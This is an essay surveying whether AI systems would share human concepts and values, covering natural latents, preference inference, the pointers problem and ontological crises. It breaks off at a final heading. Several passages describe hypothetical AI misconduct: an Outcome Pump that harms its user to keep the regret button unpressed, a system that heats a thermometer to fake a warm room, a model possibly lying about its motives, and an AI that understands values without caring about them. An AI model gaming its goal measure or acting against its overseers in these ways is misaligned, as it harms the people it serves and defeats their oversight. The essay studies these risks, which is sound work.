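Lewis applies the same reasoning to arithmetic. He considers Saul Kripke's puzzle about "quaddition", which is like addition for small numbers but gives 5 when a number is above some bound. A student who has only added small numbers has given answers that fit both rules, just as 2, 4, 8 fits both doubling and the circle rule. Lewis says the student means addition unless something about the student counts against it, because quaddition is less natural. Similarly, he thinks we should take people to want a long life, rather than to want a life lasting an even number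 of weeks if they were born on a Monday and a long life otherwise.

Lewis's claim is about what makes an interpretation of someone's thoughts correct. He explicitly denies that he is describing human psychology, so he isn't predicting that learners will prefer natural concepts. If an AI system's workings fit addition and quaddition equally well, then under his rule we should credit it with addition. But the rule doesn't prevent training from producing a system whose workings fit quaddition better.

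According to the encyclopedia, Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest that intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, if there are any, are much more likely to have a word for triangles than for figures with three to five sides, none of which is more than one and a half times as long as any other. This is closer to Wentworth's hypothesis because it is about which concepts minds will actually have.

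Critics reply that naturalness is only a projection of human interests onto the world. This is hard to refute with Lewis's own measure, which ranks properties by how briefly one can define them in perfectly natural terms. Green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in the language of physics, in which case they would rank as equally natural.

### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and David Lorell replace the ranking with two probabilistic conditions. They ask when one agent's concept must also appear, in some form, in the concepts of another agent who makes the same predictions.

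Suppose a town has two newspapers, and on Sunday each prints a recipe and the score of Saturday's football match. The editors choose their recipes independently. Let X₁ be the contents of the first paper and X₂ the contents of the second. Alice and Bob each have a model of the papers, and the two models give the same probability to every combination of scores and recipes.

Their models can still contain different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that a model uses to explain what it observes. Alice uses the actual score on the pitch to explain the papers. Bob may use a detailed account of the match, or something Alice has never thought of.

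Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent to explain every connection between X₁ and X₂. They call this mediation, and it means that the two observations are independent once the latent is known. If Λ is the latent, then

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The score meets this condition. Someone who already knows it learns nothing about the second paper by reading the first.

The other condition, redundancy, is that anyone can work out the latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Each paper gives the score, so the score meets this condition too. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

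| Latent | Does it mediate? | Is it redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| The score | Yes | Yes |
| The score and the first paper's recipe | Yes | No, the second paper doesn't give that recipe |
| Which team won, if any | No, the papers still share the exact score | Yes |
| The first paper's recipe | No | No |

The theorem is that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Let Λ be Bob's latent, which mediates, and let S be Alice's, which is redundant. The argument has four steps:

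1. S can be worked out from X₁, because S is redundant.
2. Once Bob knows Λ, X₂ gives him no further information about X₁, because Λ mediates. It therefore gives him none about S either.
3. But X₂ alone is enough to work out S, so Bob would know S if he knew both Λ and X₂.
4. Since X₂ added nothing to Λ in step 2, Λ must already have been enough.

Mathematicians write H(S | Λ) for the uncertainty about S that remains once Λ is known. In that notation, the whole argument fits on one line:

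H(S | Λ) = H(S | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(S | X₂) = 0

So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob uses. If he explains the papers by the position of every player at every moment, those positions determine the score. Likewise, if an AI system explained two samples of a gas by tracking every molecule, its latent would determine the temperature. Bob's latent may also contain much that Alice's doesn't. But if both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in their labels.

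Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice can't get this guarantee from a mediating latent that fails redundancy. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because someone who has read the first paper learns nothing more by reading it again. He could also use X₂. For the guarantee to hold in both cases, Alice's latent must be one that anyone can work out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If her latent is the score and the first paper's recipe, and Bob's is the second paper, he can't work out the recipe from his latent.

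### When the conditions hold only roughly

Two observations have an exact natural latent only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, as with the printed scores, and the observations are independent once that common value is known. Exact natural latents are rare because in practice these conditions usually hold only roughly.

A gas at equilibrium is one such case. Anyone can estimate its temperature very accurately from a small sample, and two samples far enough apart have almost nothing else in common. A loaded die is another. After 1,000 rolls, the first 500 and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, and the two halves are independent once the bias is known. Grouping the rolls into halves tightens the theorem's error bound, which grows with the number of separate observations.

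Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, while a yes-or-no question with a 90% certain answer has about 0.47 bits. They measure how far a latent is from perfect mediation using KL divergence, which compares the real probabilities with those that would hold if the latent explained every connection. It is zero when the two match. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε₁ and Alice's has redundancy error ε₂, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

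In the worked example, Carol has a coin with an unknown bias. Before she flips it, she thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which tells her whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. The median of the first batch is almost redundant. Carol can read it off the first batch, and she can usually infer it from the second, since a coin that landed mostly heads in one batch will probably do so in the other. A batch of 1,000 flips lets her estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so she may go wrong only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The probability of this is about 0.06, and the median then has roughly 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits. The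 exact calculation gives 0.058 bits.

With ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.058, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. That is the uncertainty left when someone is a little over 98% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. Because Carol can read the median off the first batch without error, the one-line argument above tightens the bound to 0.058 bits. Someone who thinks about the coin in terms of its bias can therefore nearly always recover the concept of someone who only asks which side came up more often.

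Two bits that agree 90% of the time give a very different result. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days. Both report rain on 45% of days and dry weather on another 45%. On 5% of days only the first reports rain, and on the remaining 5% only the second does.

No exact natural latent exists here. We would have to be able to compute it from either station's report alone and always get the same value. When the first station reports "rain", the second sometimes reports "rain" and sometimes "dry", so both of the second station's reports must give the same value. The same is true with the stations swapped, so the latent has only one value and can't explain why the stations agree so often.

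Alice could use the first station's report as her latent. It mediates exactly, but the second station's report leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first, out of a possible 1 bit. If Bob uses the second report as his latent, it will differ from Alice's one day in ten, even though they make the same predictions about both stations.

A third observer might suppose there is a true state of the weather, which each station independently misreports about 5% of the time. That explains the data perfectly too, but either report alone still leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the true weather. If there were eleven such stations on each side of town, the majority on each side would be wrong on fewer than one day in 100,000, so the true weather would be very nearly a natural latent. Whether a concept is natural in this sense can therefore depend on how much evidence of it there is in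 different places.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that two agents make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though it allows for errors in mediation and redundancy. It therefore sets aside Goodman's problem, because a learner who projects "green" and one who projects "grue" make different predictions.

Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide up what they observe. If they put both sports pages in X₁ and both recipes in X₂, the two observations share no information, so the score is no longer a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind observations from different places or times, which is often a sensible division, but their mathematics doesn't require that division or any other.

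Quine's rabbits raise a different difficulty. A latent for rabbits carries exactly the same information as a latent for rabbit stages, so the theorem counts them as one latent with two labels. That seems fair for most purposes, but it means Wentworth and Lorell have set Quine's question aside without answering it.

The theorem also doesn't limit how hard a translation is to find. If Bob's latent were the score written in a secret code, it would determine the score exactly, but Alice might never be able to read it. An AI system that tracked every molecule of a gas would pose a similar problem, though physicists know how to calculate temperature from the molecules. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

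They also give two less formal arguments that many minds would come to use natural latents. Suppose a friend has read the first newspaper and wants to text Bob whatever would help him predict the second, and each word costs money. The friend would send only the score, because a natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates. A system with limited capacity that has to predict some observations from others has the same reason to keep only the natural latent. A natural latent is also the largest latent that is redundant. If Bob knew that only one of the papers would arrive, but not which, the score would be all he could count on learning. So systems that have to cope with missing or unreliable inputs should often keep track of natural latents. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is part of the proof.

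The theorem also doesn't show that human values are natural latents. Suppose X₁ is what a woman buys this year and X₂ is what she buys next year. Her values would have to explain everything the two years' purchases have in common, but her income, her habits and the shops nearby explain some of it. Each year's purchases alone would also have to reveal her values, but many aims could fit the same purchases. Perhaps some other observations would work better, but Wentworth and Lorell don't propose any.

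AISafety.info considers it unlikely that any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is a natural abstraction, but some parts of human values, or some of the things people value, might be. Wentworth's original hypothesis is about the things people value. He says people care about trees, cars and other humans rather than quantum states, and he expects an AI system to share concepts like these.

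### Convergence that depends on the learner

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, offers a less ambitious account of why learners agree. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs. These animals have very different ancestors, but they evolved similar shapes because they all had to swim fast without wasting energy. The shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same water without a spine, and they look nothing like sharks.

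Learners also face common pressures. Computation uses resources in every physical system, so a learner gains by compressing what it knows. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but a handful, such as its position and momentum, is often enough. A learner that knows 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need separate facts for adding sheep and adding coins. Almost any learner can compress in these ways, so the post predicts that aliens would discover arithmetic, geometry and the idea of an object.

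Other concepts would require more shared experience. Aliens of roughly our size, living in surroundings like ours, would probably also distinguish solids from liquids and have concepts of containers and tools. If they studied Earth or learned from human data, they would probably learn our concepts of apples, chairs, money and promises. Current AI systems learn from human data, so even if they share our concept of an apple, that doesn't show that a mind without those data would have it.

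Wentworth's hypothesis explains the agreement between learners mainly by the structure of the world. On the convergent view, the agreement may also depend on similarities between the learners, so it could break down when developers change the architecture, the objective or how hard they optimise. Finding similar concepts in similar networks trained on similar data is about equally likely under either hypothesis, so it does little to settle which is right. Evidence from very different learners would help more. The post cites image classifiers that subtly altered photographs can fool, and adds that fooling a classifier is much harder if it has to compare an image at several resolutions.

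The post's author worries that a concept of goodness might be like that. Some people believe that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 3 learned a general and possibly natural concept of good. If its concept only overlaps with ours, the two could agree in very many cases and still differ where a system optimises hard for goodness. A commenter suggested that our moral ideas come from being intelligent primates who live in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Human cultures would then share those ideas, but intelligent colony-living insects might not.

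Several readers found the difference between the two hypotheses unclear. One objected that the post doesn't properly explain how a summary that is a feature of the world could differ from one that many learners under similar pressure come to use. This reader thinks the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, are close to universal. If those pressures are enough to produce convergence, they apply to every capable learner and the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. If convergence also requires a particular architecture or human data, the natural abstraction hypothesis loses most of what made it interesting. So the disagreement seems to be one of degree, about how much learners must have in common before their concepts match.

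Another reader tried to sharpen the difference, arguing that natural abstractions require one objectively best way to measure similarity, while convergent abstractions require only that the learners happen to measure it in similar ways. The measure matters because people often think of concepts as clusters of similar things, and whether things form a cluster depends on how one measures similarity. For example, three nearly identical greys, one with a hint of red, one of green and one of blue, are close together if a computer stores the amounts of red, green and blue in each, but far apart if it stores their hues.

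A defender of natural abstractions replied that information theory avoids the problem. The defender gave the example of a scatter of dots from two sources, stretched and bent until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the dots still includes two sources, and would after most other distortions too. The first reader doubted that anyone had shown this holds in general.

For natural latents, the reply is right about measurement. Relabeling everything in X₁, or everything in X₂, doesn't change mediation or redundancy as long as no information is lost. But moving information from one observation to the other can change them, as with the sports pages and the recipes. A bat, a camera and a program that reads only text might divide the world into different observations, and the theorem doesn't specify which division they should use.

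## The case that shared concepts would still leave values open

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right and a powerful AI has nearly the same concept of kindness as people do, it could still be unkind. A con artist who preys on lonely people has to understand what they long for, perhaps better than their friends do, and uses that knowledge to rob them.

People who think shared concepts would leave values open argue that an AI system could know what people value without valuing it too. They also argue that, even with the right concepts, it might fail to find out what people value, because very different values can fit everything people do and say.

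### Understanding without caring

The idea that knowledge doesn't supply aims goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. A complete description of the world would include the fact that people hate being cheated. To conclude from this that it shouldn't cheat them, a reasoner also has to care about what people hate, and learning more facts wouldn't make it care.

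Rob Bensinger of MIRI summed up this position in the title of his essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He was answering critics such as Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI confused enough to carry out "maximize human pleasure" by putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be too confused about everything else to threaten anyone. Bensinger granted that a superintelligence should be able to understand what its makers had meant. But he argued that its aims would come from code they had written earlier, when neither they nor the program understood human values well. Those aims would give it no reason to correct its makers' mistake, even once it was intelligent enough to explain the mistake to them.

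MIRI's 2017 technical agenda compares this with evolution. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for reproduction, but they haven't concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent.

Bensinger's argument depends on programmers having to write the goal before the system can understand it. But a language model already has a fair grasp of what people mean by the time developers fine-tune it, so they can draw on that understanding while the model is still weak enough to correct. Fine-tuning may not make the model care about anything, but Bensinger's point about timing has less force than it did.

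### The dispute over GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 should make people at MIRI more optimistic. His argument concerned what MIRI called value identification, the problem of writing down a function that takes any outcome and returns how good it is. He didn't accuse people at MIRI of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

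An AI that merely understands our values doesn't solve this problem, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 does answer when asked whether an outcome is good, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching those of an average person. He expected that developers would soon be able to use a model's answers to such questions as an adequate human value function.

To show that MIRI had expected this to be hard, Barnett cited Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines a device called the Outcome Pump that brings about whatever future its user specifies. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from its centre, and the device may throw her out. Adding a button for him to press if he regrets the result doesn't help, because the device makes it very unlikely that he will press it, and it can do that by dropping a burning beam on him. Barnett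 also cited a 2017 talk by Soares about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because its instructions to fill a cauldron leave out the other things Mickey cares about.

MIRI's defenders replied that Barnett had missed a step. On their account, the wishes essay was about how much detail has to get into an AI's preferences. If human values took 13,333 yes-or-no answers to specify, a superintelligence could easily have all of them in its model of the world, but its makers would still have to get them into whatever determines its aims. Errors in its aims are also harder to catch, because a robot with a false belief about where a wall is will bump into it, but nothing comparable happens to a robot with the wrong aim.

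One commenter suggested a reply Barnett could make. If a language model already contains a good value function, nobody has to install 13,333 answers, because a short instruction to do whatever the model rates highly would be enough, and that is a far smaller target. This seems right about the target's size, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about pointing a system at any target at all, and Barnett said he was uncertain how hard that is.

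One critic agreed that GPT-4's judgement was "pretty good" but thought a good outcome would require something much better. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement, and he pointed out that the earlier essays hadn't done so. Another commenter suspected that by "human values" Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI often meant what people would conclude after a long and idealised process of reflection. GPT-4 is much better evidence about values in the first sense.

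Barnett has a fairly good case on the history. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". One later reviewer of the post thought the whole community, not just MIRI, had once considered it impossible to safely get approximate human values into a convenient form, and had since changed its mind. But Soares remembered people arguing all along that an AI could learn about values by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans, and that the hard part was making it care.

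The history matters less than whether current models act on the judgements they give. Barnett emphasised this when he restated his argument a year later, saying that language models usually do what the user meant and don't follow instructions to a literal extreme. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also considers whether GPT-4 only predicts human morality, or lies about its motives. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its training generalised much as a person's might. He adds that that explanation wouldn't imply that smarter-than-human systems will be easy to align.

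More recent evidence suggests some caution in using a model's answers to predict what it will do as an agent, meaning a model that acts by operating software. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) contains 4,335 tasks in which an agent has to choose between conflicting values. It gave four mainstream models the same dilemmas as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out, and the same model often showed strikingly different priorities in the two formats. This doesn't mean the models' answers were lies, since people who rank honesty first on a questionnaire also tell white lies.

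An AI may not have to care about the same outcomes as people to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important motivations are those that make a system reject options for rogue behaviour. A bank clerk who never takes money from the till is safe to employ even if he doesn't care whether the bank succeeds. On this view, the motivations needn't be built from human concepts, as long as they produce safe behaviour on every dangerous input the system actually meets. This is less demanding than giving the system the whole of human values, but developers still have to achieve it in cases they haven't tested.

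### What a choice of lunch reveals

A system that did care about people's values would still have to find out what they are. The obvious way is to infer them from what people do, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers assume that a person's choices come from a reward function, which assigns each option a number for how much the person values it, and they work backwards from the choices to the numbers.

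Suppose a woman picks cake over salad at 7 lunches out of 10. A common assumption is that people choose the option they value more often than the other, but not always:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ))

Here P is the probability that she picks cake, Δ is how much more she values cake than salad, and β is how reliably her choices follow her values. For P to be 0.7, βΔ must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Many combinations of β and Δ give that product.

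| β | Δ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | She mildly prefers cake and chooses fairly reliably |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | She strongly prefers cake but chooses erratically |
| −1 | −0.85 | She prefers salad and tends to choose what she likes less |

An assistant ordering her lunch would buy cake if it believed either of the top two rows, and might cross town for the cake if it believed the middle row. If it believed the bottom row, it would buy salad.

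Watching another thousand lunches would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise. Offering more dishes helps a little. If she picks cake over fruit 6 times in 10, then β times the difference in value between cake and fruit is about 0.41, so the difference between cake and salad is about twice the difference between cake and fruit. But that ratio is the same for every β, so we can't use it to tell how strong her preferences are, or even whether she prefers cake to the other dishes.

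She may also have no preference. Under this formula, someone who valued the two dishes equally would pick each half the time. But a habit of taking cake at 7 lunches in 10, regardless of how much she values either dish, would explain her choices just as well.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They imagine an observer who already knows a person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R and a planner p, the process, including all the person's biases, that turns the reward into behavior. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

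Let R_π be a reward function that gives 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does and 0 for doing anything else. At least three pairs then fit:

- a rational planner, which always takes the action with the highest reward, together with R_π;
- an anti-rational planner, which always takes the action with the lowest reward, together with −R_π;
- a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces π, together with a reward of zero for everything.

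The anti-rational pair fits the person's behavior because reversing the rewards and then choosing the worst option produces the original choice. The planner that ignores rewards fits any reward function, so the person's behavior can't rule any out. Armstrong and Mindermann call this an instance of Hume's problem, since an observer who knows the person's every action still can't conclude what would be good for them.

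When many hypotheses fit, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits can be run to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Each of the three pairs above needs only a program for π and a few more lines, so all three are about as simple as a pair can be.

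The same reasoning shows that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A programmer can take a sensible account of what someone wants and where they go wrong, and reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward in a few lines of code without changing its predictions.

These proofs require a reasonable programming language, one in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible pair in a single character, but only if they already knew which pair was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs above, but not combinations that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

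Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible pair is more complex than the three bad ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. This is only a conjecture, which they support with examples of intricate human error. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of human values and errors would have to include the size of this effect for every product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but their main point doesn't depend on it, because simplicity would fail to pick out the sensible pair even if that pair were as simple as its reversal.

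### How far human error and testimony narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people already know a lot about one another. Nobody who sees a woman eating cake wonders whether she hates it and always chooses wrongly. They conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Those assumptions don't come from observation alone, so developers would have to supply them to an AI in some form.

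Modest assumptions can narrow the possibilities considerably. Suppose that cake and salad cost the same until the price of cake rises by a dollar, and that the woman then picks cake at only 5 lunches in 10. If her choices still follow the formula, the extra dollar exactly offsets her preference for cake, so she values cake a dollar more than salad. For β = −1 to fit these choices too, she would have to prefer having less money. Assuming that she likes money therefore rules out the bottom row of the table and makes it possible to measure in dollars how much she likes cake. The assumption is very safe, but her choices didn't establish it, because someone who hated money and systematically chose against her own preferences would have bought the same lunches.

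Knowledge of human error helps in a similar way. Suppose the cake has always stood at the front of the counter. When the canteen swaps the dishes, she goes from choosing cake 7 times in 10 to 3 times in 10. It now looks as if she had no preference between the two and was taking whichever was nearer. A psychologist might call that a bias, but perhaps she dislikes reaching across the counter and wanted the nearer dish. The experiment shows that position influences her choice, but someone still has to judge whether that influence is a mistake.

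The proof still applies if the observer asks her what she wants. She might say that she would like to eat more salad but gives in to temptation, which is good evidence for most purposes. But her answers are part of her policy, so an observer who knows the whole policy already knows what she would say. R_π would reward her both for eating the cake and for saying that she regrets it. To learn what she values from her answer, the observer has to assume that she is usually honest and right about herself.

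Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt how far that assumption holds. People's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people have blind spots about their own biases. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about which choice in an experiment was rational, some changed their minds. These problems probably matter little for cake, which most people have had plenty of practice judging. They should matter much more for choices that nobody has faced before, such as how far to alter human genes. People also disagree about such choices.

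An observer might do better by looking at how someone decides. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win, having guessed from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. She makes the same move either way. If the observer could read her decision procedure, they might find that she calculates the odds from the cards and calls when she is likely to win, or that she studies Bob's behaviour and calls when she is likely to lose.

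But the observer would first have to know which part of the procedure stands for the cards and which stands for Bob. That looks easy in a computer program with clearly named variables, but a brain has no such labels.

Language models may have learned many of our normative assumptions from human text, and one could probably infer that the woman at lunch likes cake. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore probably less of an obstacle in practice than it was when researchers hoped to learn values from behaviour alone, though developers would still have to get a model to act on such judgements.

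### The pointers problem

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a difficulty that remains even if a person is perfectly rational. People value things in their own model of the world, and some of those things can't be observed directly. For example, a person sees a friend smile and infers that the friend is happy, so the friend's happiness is a latent variable in the person's model. Yet the person wants the friend to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with a convincing smile.

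Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a remote country. The pictures don't show it, so he ranks that world as high as a similar one without a genocide. He ranks another world low because its pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may learn that he doesn't mind genocide as long as it stays out of the news.

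The AI could ask him to rank its possible actions instead, but this works only if he can predict what the actions would lead to. Some actions might not fit into his model of the world at all. A medieval farmer, for example, couldn't have given a useful opinion on genetic engineering. Getting an AI to report relevant facts that people can't see for themselves is a separate research problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

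Many things that people care about also never affect their choices. Suppose a man values his own comfort and the happiness of a stranger he will never meet. Let c(a) be his comfort if he takes action a, let h be the stranger's happiness, and let w be how much he cares about it. The value to him of taking action a is

U(a) = c(a) + w × h

Nothing he does changes h, so when he compares action a with action b, the stranger drops out:

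U(a) − U(b) = c(a) − c(b)

He will act the same way whether w is zero or enormous. But a powerful AI acting for him might be able to help or harm the stranger, and then w would matter a great deal.

Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this kind of gap the value generalization problem, since an AI has to predict most of what people value from the small part they can demonstrate. The AI may be able to infer some values from others. If the man gives money to strangers in his own town, he probably cares somewhat about strangers elsewhere. But this is another assumption about people, and some people do care only about their neighbours.

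Even if an AI learned how much someone cared about everything in their model of the world, it would still have to work out what those things correspond to in reality. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts the person's model, it will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts. If it uses its own better model, nothing in that model will correspond to what the person values. Wentworth is more hopeful about some other cases. Trees form a pattern that repeats in many places, and an observer can learn about others by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise what people mean by "tree". His later work with Lorell on natural latents can be read as an attempt to say when such a match exists.

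### What becomes of a goal when the ontology changes

The AI's own goals can have the same problem. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) considers a system whose programmers define its goal in one ontology, or set of basic concepts, which the system later replaces with a better one. For example, they might tell a system that knows only classical physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the system later adopts quantum physics, atoms may no longer be among its basic concepts, and its goal would then refer to something missing from its model of the world.

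De Blanc rejects defining the goal in terms of what the system senses, even though its sensors stay the same when its ontology changes. His reason is that the programmers want a warm room, not a high thermometer reading. A system whose only goal was a high reading might hold a match to the thermometer.

He proposes translating each state in the new ontology into the old states it most resembles, then giving it the value those states had. To judge a translation, he translates a state from one model into the other, predicts what an action would do there, and translates the result back. With a good translation, this prediction agrees with the one made directly in the first model, and the two models agree about what the system will sense. He measures the disagreement with KL divergence and searches for the translation that minimizes it.

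He tested this on a system whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it models as having four locations. It can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best translation from ten runs of the search was as follows.

| Location in the new corridor | Matching location in the old one |
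|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

So the system should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions that one might conceivably want it to stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than in the system's original model.

The right-hand end is an easy case because the system can detect when it is there. If its goal had been location 2, the translation would give full value to the new location 2 and about half to the new location 3. That may be fine if the programmers had wanted the system next to the left-hand end. But if they had wanted it a third of the way along the corridor, the best place would now be between new locations 2 and 3. The old ontology didn't distinguish these two goals, so the programmers had no reason to say which they meant.

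De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large ontology. Even without it, the concept of temperature should carry over to quantum physics, because temperature is very nearly a natural latent. Goals are harder to carry over when they refer to things that were never natural latents or never existed.

People also have to reinterpret their goals when they change their minds about the world, and de Blanc suggests studying how they do it. A widow who leaves out food for her husband's ghost might stop if she no longer believed in ghosts, or she might carry on because the ritual comforts her children. A translation the system chose for predictive accuracy wouldn't reveal which she would want. One of Wentworth's readers argued that researchers shouldn't look for a general rule to impose in such cases, because people may have preferences about how their values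 are carried into a new ontology.

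## The case that there is no single human reading to match

Some researchers doubt a premise of the arguments so far, that people share a single reading of the data. Botanists call the tomato a fruit, for example, but in 1893 the US Supreme Court went by the ordinary meaning of the word and ruled that it was a vegetable for tax purposes. A system meant to classify tomatoes as humans do could have given either answer. If many concepts are like this, developers have to decide whose reading a system should match before they can ask whether it does.

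### How much people's concepts differ

The tomato might be a rare borderline case. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people differ over common words by asking 1,799 people in the United States about one familiar animal or politician each. Someone asked about finches, for example, answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't guessing.

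A statistical model then grouped people who gave similar answers. It was set up to favor few groups, adding another only if that made the answers much easier to predict. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

Ten versions of "finch" would hardly matter if 95 people in 100 held the same one, so Marti and colleagues estimated the chance that two people picked at random hold the same version of a concept. It was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. If the chance is 70%, at least 70% of people hold the most common version, but if it is 14%, at most about 37% do.

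People were mostly unaware of these differences. When guessing how many others in 100 would agree with each of their answers, they typically said about two thirds, even when almost nobody agreed. Their guesses rose only on questions where more than about 80% of people agreed.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. The model found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

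Calling each group's version a different concept may be a little strong. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful might picture the same seal but mean different things by "graceful". Both people could also pick out the seals at a zoo. This shared understanding may be enough for most conversations about seals, though it's less likely to be enough for an argument about a politician.

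Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, looked for the sources of such differences in a large public dataset of word associations, in which people read a word and typed the first three words that came to mind. Durstewitz used a neural network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, so that the distance between two lists showed how differently two people had responded. Across 7,619 words, people's answers were slightly more alike for concrete words than for abstract ones. For 10 of 25 social and economic words, including "education" and "society", answers differed more between people who were further apart in age. These effects were small, with correlations no higher than about 0.2, so most of the variation must come from something else.

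### A language model near the human average

Durstewitz also gave the word-association task to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google DeepMind language model. The 25 words in this test covered sensitive subjects such as violence, discrimination and mental health, where a difference between people and a model could do harm. The model responded to each word 20 times.

On 22 of the 25 words, the model was closer to a given person, on average, than people were to each other. It was further away only on "suicide", perhaps because developers train models to respond to that subject with special care. On "gender" and "addiction", the typical distance between the model and a person did not differ from the typical distance between two people.

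A model can be closer to people than they are to each other without being much like any of them. Suppose five customers wear shoe sizes 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44. Two of them picked at random differ by 4 sizes on average. Size 40 differs from a customer's size by only 2.4 on average, but it fits just one of the five. The result for the 22 words is what we'd expect from a model whose answers lie near the middle of the human range.

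The model's answers also varied less than people's on all 25 words, with human variability about 3.4 times greater on average. Durstewitz suggests that fine-tuning on human ratings may pull a model towards the average of what people prefer. The comparison is a bit unfair, though, because one model answered 20 times, while the human answers came from many different people. One person answering 20 times would probably repeat themselves a lot too. The lack of variety may still matter, because a single model can answer millions of people who would have answered one another in many different ways.

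These results count somewhat against the idea that a language model's concepts must be alien, at least for everyday associations. They are little evidence of how a system would apply a concept or what it would do with it. A burglar and a detective might both respond to "burglary" with "theft", "house" and "night". Durstewitz points out that free associations match people's descriptions of themselves and their behaviour only moderately well, and that three words can't express how the parts of a complicated idea fit together.

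The test also covered only one model, which newer models have since surpassed. The test's "human average" is mostly an average of Western English speakers, measured with a network trained mainly on English text.

### Principles need someone to apply them

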